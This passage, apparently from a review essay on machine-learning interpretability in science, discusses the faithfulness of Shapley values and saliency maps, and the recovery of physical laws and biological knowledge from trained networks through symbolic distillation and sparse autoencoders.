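Identifiability also doesn't help much when data are scarce. In a weighted sum of A and B, both weights are identifiable because A and B sometimes differ. But with 200 ordinary patients, almost all the information about which one matters comes from the four in whom they differ. The scientist would do better to look for 200 patients in whom A and B differ, because the rule based on A would be right for about 180 of them and the rule based on B for about 20.

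## Whether explanations are faithful to the black box

When no readable model predicts as well as a black box, scientists have to rely on an explanation of the black box, and that explanation may be wrong about what the model computes. Many popular explanation methods have done badly in tests. Some are insensitive to the model. Others compute a well-defined quantity correctly, but their users mistake it for something else.

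### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Shapley values come from the theory of games, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. In machine learning, the inputs take the place of the players, and the winnings are the amount by which one prediction exceeds the model's average prediction. The credit for input $i$ is the average change in the expected prediction when a program learns $i$, over every order in which it could learn the inputs:

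$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, $S_R$ is the set of inputs before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists four conditions that only this formula meets, including that an input gets zero if adding it never changes $v(S)$.

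*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the explanation has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs.

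The model can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide how to fill the gap. One option is to use the correlations in the data, in which case learning that $x_2 = 1$ also settles that $x_1 = 1$. Another is to draw the missing input independently, as if the two had nothing to do with each other. The expected predictions are then:

| How missing inputs are filled in | Neither known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known |
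|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the correlations | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independently | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the calculation keeps the correlations between inputs, the input added first raises the expected prediction by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.25, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$. If the calculation fills in missing inputs independently, $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

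The 0.5 and 0 describe the model, whereas the equal split describes the data, in which $x_2$ is just as informative as $x_1$. A model that returned $x_2$ instead would get the same equal split, because filling in from the correlations only runs a model on combinations that occur, where the two models give the same output. Independent filling-in can tell them apart, but only by running them on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, where nobody has checked the predictions.

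Janzing and colleagues think independent filling-in is the right way to explain a model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that the version based on correlations is very sensitive to sparse data. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and reset the inputs to their average values, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling-in. The ranking based on correlations included inputs that the model hardly used, and changing those inputs doesn't help applicants get a loan.

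The result was the opposite when the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up their activity plus some noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Filling in values from the correlations was less faithful to this model but recovered more of the 40 genes, presumably because it gave some credit to the right gene even when the model had kept a correlated one instead. A different linear model, which spreads its weight over correlated genes, had a similar advantage without any change to the explanation method.

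### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps made from plain gradients changed a great deal, as they should if they depend on what the network learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized.

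The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained network.

With another method, Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately when the team randomised the network's layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after many layers had been randomised, so a person could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation of a network that no longer recognised anything.

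In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A picture of one digit on a blank background has little to highlight besides the digit, so even a random network might produce the right map. They built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

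Guided Backpropagation depends on the network in some tasks, but that doesn't make its maps informative in the tasks where they hardly changed. A scientist with ordinary images may not know which kind of task she has. Passing the test also proves little, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass too.

### Explanations that change while the prediction does not

Explanations can also be too sensitive. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation map looked like the map for a cat. A program adjusted the pixels over a few thousand steps, bringing the map closer to the target while penalising any change in the network's output. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, and the output hardly changed. The team did this on 100 images for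 each of six explanation methods, and the network's classification never changed.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the function that the network computes. A function of one input can behave in the same way:

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$$

In $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$, the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.001, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. An explanation that reports the slope is correct at every point but gives a poor idea of how $f$ rises overall. Averaging the slope over a short stretch gives about 1. Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the network in a similar way, only when computing the explanation, and could recover the original maps.

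Most scientists don't have to worry about doctored images, but they can't assume that nearly identical images have similar explanations. So it is worth adding a little noise to an image and checking that its explanation map stays about the same.

### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Suppose a model predicts crop yield from rainfall alone. Its average prediction is 5 tonnes, and it predicts 6 for a field with 600 millimetres of rain. The Shapley value for rainfall must be +1 tonne, because rainfall is the only input. The value is the same whether predicted yield is rising or falling with rainfall at 600 millimetres, so a farmer can't tell from it whether more rain would raise the prediction. If the model predicts exactly 5 tonnes for another field, the Shapley value there is zero, however steeply predicted yield rises with rainfall at that point.

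Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then the credit for an input depends only on its own function.

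Suppose a user wants to tell models that rise near a certain point from models that fall there, and adopts some rule for deciding from the attribution alone. Call the rule's success rate on rising models its sensitivity and its success rate on falling models its specificity, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. If the family of models is flexible enough, as most families of neural networks are, then

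$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the point but differ further away by just enough to give them the same attribution.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image result matters less because the team asked about single pixels.

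The SHAP values correctly describe how a prediction differs from the average, but users often read them as an answer to a what-if question. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result.

They propose answering the what-if question directly, by changing the input and running the model again. The farmer needs only one more prediction, at 610 millimetres. Harder questions take more runs. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in any of ten pixels can move a network's output by more than 1%, without false alarms, provided that the output never changes too abruptly. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly advise defining the quantity of interest before choosing a method.

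### Explanations that are hard to compute

Some faithful explanations exist but take too long to find. One kind is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that uses a model to reject papers. If the model rejects every paper that is longer than 10 pages and in small type, regardless of content, then those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Short reasons are the most informative, so they asked how hard it is to find the shortest one.

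A computer can solve the problem quickly for linear models. For decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no program can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the model's size. The problem is even harder for neural networks. Oh cites similar proofs by Adolfi and colleagues about finding concise circuits inside networks.

Exact Shapley values can also be infeasible to compute. The 120 blood proteins in the Alzheimer's dataset have about $10^{36}$ subsets, far too many to try. But the structure of some models allows a shortcut. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with independent filling-in, exact values are quick to compute for linear regression, single decision trees, and collections of trees that add up their scores. They are intractable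 for neural networks, even very simple ones, and for collections of trees that vote on a category. If the filling-in follows the correlations of an ordinary dataset, exact values are intractable even for one tree.

The Alzheimer's model adds up the outputs of 96 rounds of trees to produce a score, so exact Shapley values for that score are feasible to compute. These values can be exactly right about one well-defined quantity, even though they make the trees no easier to follow. That fits poorly with *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which reasons much as Rudin does about perfect copies and concludes that an explanation of a black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

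Readable models can also be hard to explain in this technical sense. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that when inputs vary continuously, the shortest sufficient reason is quick to compute for additive models with smooth curves but hard for tree-based ones such as EBMs. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for smooth additive models that predict a number, but hard for additive models that give a yes-or-no answer. People can still read these models by looking at their curves.

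All these proofs concern how the difficulty grows in the worst case. They don't show that an approximate explanation of a particular network is bad, or even that an exact one would take long to find.

### Recent evaluations

Researchers now have many ways to score faithfulness, but the scores often conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three:

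- Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the changes in output when someone changes the inputs.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction drops when someone removes the inputs that the explanation names as important.
- Sufficiency measures how far the prediction drops when someone keeps only those inputs, so a small drop is good.

Suppose a model sounds an alarm if either of two sensors detects smoke. Both have detected it, but an explanation names only the first sensor. Keeping only that sensor leaves the alarm on, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. Removing that sensor also leaves the alarm on, because the second is enough to trigger it, so the explanation gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness.

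Some methods pass a test by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure of whether the attributions add up to the difference in output, which any complete method passes trivially. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compared two attribution methods on nine measures of quality. One method did better on three measures, the other did better on two, and there was no clear difference on the remaining four. Someone who reads that a method is "more faithful" therefore needs to know which measure the researchers used.

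Removing inputs also creates cases unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to their strangeness instead of the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated margin, and only if the developers trained the model to handle changes of that kind. Developers can meet the second condition by training a model on cases with missing inputs, but scientists explaining a model that somebody else has already trained may not be able to.

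Mechanistic interpretability allows a more direct test, in which researchers alter a network's internal activity and see whether the effects match the explanation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1 [schnell], a network that generates images. It does the tracing in a replacement model that imitates the original with more readable parts, so an accurate trace of the replacement could still be wrong about the original. To check, the team switched off the 30 most influential features for each traced image, one at a time, in the original network and compared the effects on the other features with the predicted ones. The agreement was comparable to an earlier result for a language model.

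SHAP did less well in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). The team studied 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared SHAP's score for each feature with the effect of steering the network by changing that feature's activity. SHAP's importance ranking correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 in a linear version of the experiment and 0.28 in a version with a small neural network. Both correlations are better than chance but leave most of the variation unexplained.

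On direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, SHAP's correlation in the linear version was close to zero. The weights of the linear model, which anyone can read without SHAP, reached 0.41. One possible reason is that, for a linear model with independent filling-in, the Shapley value of an input is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

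The sign therefore flips whenever the input is below average, although the direction of its effect has not changed.

### How faithful a source of hypotheses has to be

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 would be a poor basis for describing how the network works. But an unreliable explanation can still help a laboratory choose its experiments, as the example of the 20 genes showed. In the simulated leukaemia data, the less faithful explanation was better for this purpose, because a biologist wants to find the right gene whether or not the model used it.

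The kind of error matters as well as the amount. A laboratory that both switches genes off and boosts them can cope with an attribution that gets the direction of a gene's effect wrong, though it has to run twice as many experiments. It can't make up for a gene wrongly scored as zero, because nobody will test that gene.

Testing doesn't remove every false suggestion. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 genes suggested by an explanation, and each test detects 80% of real effects but also gives a positive result for 5% of genes that have no effect. If 25 of the genes matter, the laboratory will find about 20 of them, along with about 4 false positives. If the explanation is poor and only 5 matter, it will find about 4 real effects and 5 false ones, so more than half of its positive results will be wrong. A laboratory with a less faithful explanation may therefore need to repeat its experiments before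 trusting the results, unless the explanation's errors happen to point to genes that matter.

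## Whether a law can be recovered from a network that predicts well

A faithful explanation of a network teaches scientists little about nature if the network never learned anything general in the first place. Planetary motion is a good place to check for this, because physicists already know the right answer. According to Newton, two bodies attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

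where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Several teams have trained networks to predict orbits and then tried to get this law back out of them.

### Turning a network into an equation

Symbolic regression can find short equations, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) get around this with symbolic distillation, in which they train a neural network first and then fit equations to its parts.

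The network has two main parts. The first takes a pair of particles and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and the second part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it, but it doesn't require the messages to be forces.

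If each message has 100 numbers, the network can spread information over them in any way that works. So the team also trained versions with only as many numbers per message as the space had dimensions, and versions with a penalty that pushed most of the 100 numbers towards zero. In two dimensions, two numbers then have to encode everything that one particle contributes to another's acceleration. Because the network adds the messages together, those numbers must also add up as forces do. If training goes well, they should be the components of the force, measured along rotated or stretched axes.

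The team tested this on simulations of four or eight particles under six force laws. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the true forces accounted for about 3% of the variation in the unrestricted network's messages and practically all of it in the penalised network's. The penalty failed for electric charges, but limiting each message to two numbers worked.

The team then used symbolic regression to fit an equation to the messages. For springs with a natural length of 1, it returned an expression that is almost exactly equal to

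$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y)$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations of the two particles along each axis. The first bracket is zero when $r = 1$ and changes sign there, just as a spring pulls when stretched and pushes when compressed. The formula is the correct spring law for the component of the force along a tilted axis.

Fitting the parts separately greatly reduces the number of equations to search. If each of two parts has a billion candidate equations, there are $10^{18}$ combinations to search when fitting both at once, but only two billion equations when fitting them one at a time.

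Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem for which nobody knew the equation. They took 215,854 clumps of dark matter from a simulated universe and predicted the excess density at each clump from its own properties and those of its neighbours. The distilled formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Then they repeated the exercise without the densest 20% of clumps and tested the results on those:

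| | Error on the kind of clump used in training | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula distilled from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was better on familiar clumps, but the formula was much better on unfamiliar ones. The team understood parts of the formula, such as the greater influence of close and heavy neighbours, but not yet all of it.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

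In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied symbolic distillation to the real solar system. They used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals, with 30 years for training and three for testing. They did not give the network any masses.

The team built a good deal of Newton's mechanics into the network. It divides the total message reaching each body by a number that it learns for that body. This is Newton's second law, $F = ma$, with the learned number as the mass. Whenever one body sends a message to another, the network sends the exact opposite message back, which is Newton's third law. The team also rotated the whole solar system at random during training, so that the network could not favour any direction, and put distances on a logarithmic scale.

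Symbolic regression then tried more than 100 million equations, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravity. The learned masses were off by about 9% on average. The errors tended to be larger for bodies that barely pull on anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so only its pull on other bodies reveals its mass. When the team replaced the neural part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

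The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula was about as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses.

Beisbart described this case as "explanation in, explanation out", and Lemos and colleagues agree that they needed the prior knowledge. But they didn't build in how the force depends on mass and distance, so the network and the equation search did recover that part of the law. It is harder to say what physicists could have done without the laws of motion. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a network with no restrictions on the form of its equations. It came to describe an orbit by combinations of the distance and the rate at which the distance changes, which are sensible variables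 for an orbit. The researchers recognised these combinations by comparing the network's internal activity with quantities they already knew.

### A network that predicts orbits without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a network with much less built in. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network used in large language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next position from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

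To find out whether the network had picked up Newton's law along the way, the team fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five different samples. The result was a different formula each time. Two of them were

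$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

In the first, the force doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law in all five samples.

The disagreement among the formulas shows that the network had no single law of force that carried over to the new task. The formulas are not evidence that the network contained five strange laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when the predictions are poor, the formula mostly fits their errors.

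A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to account for distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other. Its predictions implied a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, which ignores one of the masses and falls off exponentially with distance instead of with the square of the distance.

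### Testing what a network falls back on

The force experiment tests for one quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also propose a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to fill in when it has only a few examples. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, those patterns should depend on positions, velocities and masses.

The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler experiments, where a walker moves along a corridor with a few positions. A network learns to predict the next step from a list of earlier ones. Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right" finish in the same place. To test whether the network relies on the walker's position, the researchers:

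1. give every position a random label, 0 or 1;
2. fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 walks, each labelled according to where it ends;
3. use the copy to label walks it has not seen;
4. repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

If position is what matters to the network, two walks that end in the same place should get the same label every time, and two that end in different places should often get different ones. So there are two scores. Write $\hat m(x)$ for the label the network gives to walk $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the place where the walk ends. Then

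$$\text{respect for state} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{separation of states} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Both measures are needed because a network that labelled every walk 1 would score perfectly on the first. The team rescales them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In a corridor with five positions, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, yet it scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for separation. In the board game Othello, where the state is the board, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62. One never trained on it scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had not made the network any more likely to rely on the board.

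Vafa and colleagues have a plausible account of what it relied on instead. Different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network trained only to predict the next move can do so without distinguishing them. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the right set of legal moves.

Orbital states vary continuously, so the probe measures how closely the network's predictions for one input track its predictions for another, and compares the result with that of a model that has the true state. The transformer did poorly here too, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

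The probe can only test for a state that somebody has thought of, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. If a network represented orbits in some valid but unfamiliar way, the probe would show only a poor match to Newton's laws.

### Newton with two positions, Kepler with a hundred

Posner and colleagues took the orbit result as evidence that structure has to be encouraged during training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, gives that view some support, because a few changes to the training altered what a transformer learned. Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a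 bin's true position had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. The network therefore had no accurate map of positions from which to compute the force, which depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates. But the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

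The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's mechanics gives the next position approximately as

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path according to the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$ that gravity produces. A network that receives only two positions has to compute this bend. One that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, roughly as Kepler did before Newton.

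The team then looked for linear combinations of the network's internal activity that matched either the force or the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

So the better predictor was the less general one. The ellipse predicts further ahead more accurately because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. But it describes only one planet going around one sun, whereas Newton's law of force still applies if a third heavy body comes close.

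This is a problem for scientists who plan to train the most accurate model and then explain it. They would choose the network with 100 positions, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would give them Kepler's ellipses. That is real knowledge about planets, and Newton built on it. But comparing accuracy on more orbits of the same kind would lead them away from the more general law. Breiman's advice to prefer the more accurate model therefore works better when the test includes unfamiliar cases, like the densest clumps of dark matter. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in such cases, but this is still speculation.

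The two orbit studies also conflict less directly than they seem to. All the planets in the simpler dataset orbit the same sun, with the same time step, so the network did not have to account for different masses. The choice of two positions came from knowing that Newton's equation needs only two. Liu and colleagues read the force out of the network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it for a new task.

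Being able to read a system's state out of a model doesn't guarantee that the model correctly predicts how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated pole on a cart. They gave a controller an exact description of the pole's state but added errors to its predictions of how the state would change. Probes could still recover the state perfectly, but the predictions and the control both got worse. They also tested three learned systems on simple control tasks, and some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

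Liu and colleagues point out that their probes worked only because they knew what to look for. A physicist before Newton would have had no force values to compare with the network's activity. Symbolic distillation has an advantage here because the equation search doesn't need a target that someone has already named. But it does need a network that someone has designed so that its parts correspond to something in nature.

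### How a sparse autoencoder works

Biologists seldom have a single law to look for, but they have long catalogues of known genes, binding sites and pathways. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to see how much of this known biology appears in networks trained on biological data.

The tool is necessary because the individual numbers in a network's activity rarely stand for one thing each. Suppose a network describes each gene with only two numbers but has learned three concepts. It could give each concept its own direction:

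- cell division: $(1,\ 0)$
- immune response: $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- protein folding: $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$

Neither number has a clear meaning alone, because each changes with more than one concept. But if only one concept usually applies at a time, someone who knew the three directions could read the activity $(-1,\ 1.74)$ as "immune response, strength 2".

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from many examples of the network's activity. It turns an activity list $\mathbf x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $\mathbf z$, sets most of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the original from the rest:

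$$\mathbf z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x - \boldsymbol\mu) + \mathbf b\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf z + \boldsymbol\mu$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average activity, TopK keeps only the largest few strengths, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $\mathbf b$ to make $\hat{\mathbf x}$ as close to $\mathbf x$ as possible. Training does not name the features, so researchers usually interpret them afterwards by comparing them with existing annotations, as *ProtSAE* (2025) describes. A feature is therefore easiest to recognise when it matches something biologists already know.

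### Networks trained on single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are networks, each trained on measurements of gene activity in more than 30 million individual cells. They learn by predicting some of a cell's genes, or the activity of those genes, from others. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of both networks. In Geneformer, each autoencoder turned 1,152 numbers into 4,608 features and kept 32 of them active at a time.

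To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether any known category of genes was overrepresented among them. About 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 features matched at least one category, as did 31% of scGPT's 24,527. One feature was most active for genes involved in cell division. Kendiukhov also switched off 50 of Geneformer's labelled features one at a time. For the median feature, this changed the network's output about 2.4 times as much for genes in the feature's category as for other genes, so the network was using these features.

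The results were much weaker for gene regulation. Transcription factors are proteins that turn other genes up or down, and biologists have lists of which factor controls which genes. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on data from cells in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes tested. Of those 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors, and the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of them.

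Kendiukhov had trained the autoencoders on a single type of cell, so they might have been at fault. New autoencoders, trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well, raised the number of matches from 3 to 5. None of the original three was among the five, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself.

That is probably right, but the test was not very sensitive. On average only two or three features changed per gene, which left few chances for a match, and the lists of known targets are far from complete. Better evidence comes from a follow-up study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which switched off features in one layer and measured the effect on features in later layers. Among connections between labelled features, about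 53% joined features that shared a known category. One chain in Geneformer ran from detecting DNA damage to halting cell division, in the same order as in a real cell. But when Kendiukhov compared the circuits with experiments on real genes, the circuits predicted the correct direction of change only 56.4% of the time, little better than chance.

The word "causal" in that title refers to effects within the network. Switching off a feature shows how it affects later layers, but the chain for DNA damage could appear just because the genes involved tend to be active together. A network that has to fill in missing genes can do well by learning which genes go together, without learning which genes control which.

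### Networks trained on proteins

Results look more encouraging for protein networks, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a small version of one such network, ESM-2, and found that far more features than individual neurons matched known biological concepts. Changing a feature's strength altered the network's predictions in interpretable ways, even for amino acids elsewhere in the protein.

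Larger networks seem to contain more recognisable biology. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features with 476 concepts from a protein database. In a version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, the features matched 15% to 20% of the concepts, depending on the type of autoencoder. In a version with 3 billion, they matched 49%. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used 16,384 features from a newer network with 6 billion parameters. A language model had written a description of each feature, and 2,984 of the descriptions were for places where other molecules bind. The descriptions are useful labels, but each is a guess until somebody tests it.

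The features can also point to gaps in biologists' records. Suppose a feature is active on nearly every protein known to have a certain binding site, and also on one protein with no such site on record. The database may be missing an entry, and a laboratory can test whether the protein has the site. *InterPLM* suggests new annotations in this way.

The contrast between proteins and cells is partly due to researchers asking different questions. Kendiukhov found that about half of Geneformer's features matched known categories, which is hardly a failure. The poor results came from testing what happens when someone changes a gene. Researchers studying proteins mostly asked the easier question of whether features match known categories, so their success doesn't show that protein networks have learned mechanisms any better than single-cell networks have.

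### An algorithm taken out of scGPT

A network that has learned little about regulation may still contain something worth extracting. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for an internal map of how blood cells develop from stem cells into mature types. AI agents ran an automated search that tested dozens of possible maps of different biological processes and rejected most of them before this one passed.

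For the extraction, Kendiukhov first copied weight matrices from scGPT without changing them. A small trainable layer then reduced their output to ten numbers per cell, arranged so that cells a few developmental steps apart ended up close together. Finally, simple models used the ten numbers for particular tasks. The result runs without the rest of scGPT.

The main test was to put cells from other donors in order of development. The extracted algorithm's order had an average correlation of 0.44 with the accepted stages, ignoring which end it put first, compared with 0.33 for the best established method. The algorithm was also the best at distinguishing two kinds of T cell. Results on other tasks were mixed. The raw gene measurements were slightly better than the algorithm for identifying a cell's exact stage, and the map did not transfer well to a small set of lung data.

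Kendiukhov then greatly shrank the algorithm. The weights from one of scGPT's 96 attention heads, the units that combine information from different genes, did about as well on the classification tasks as the original combination of many heads. A more compressed version had 64 components, and four of them accounted for two thirds of the accuracy lost when Kendiukhov removed the components one at a time. The genes with the most weight in those four belonged to recognisable groups, such as those that distinguish B cells from T cells. Without the other 60, however, accuracy at identifying a cell's branch of development fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

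This is closer to symbolic distillation than to a list of labelled features, because it produces a small working model that biologists can take apart and compare with other methods. It depends on prior knowledge much as the recovery of Newton's law did. The trainable layer learned from a developmental tree that biologists had already drawn, so the algorithm places cells on a known tree and could not have discovered that the tree was wrong.

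## Whether either approach reveals causes

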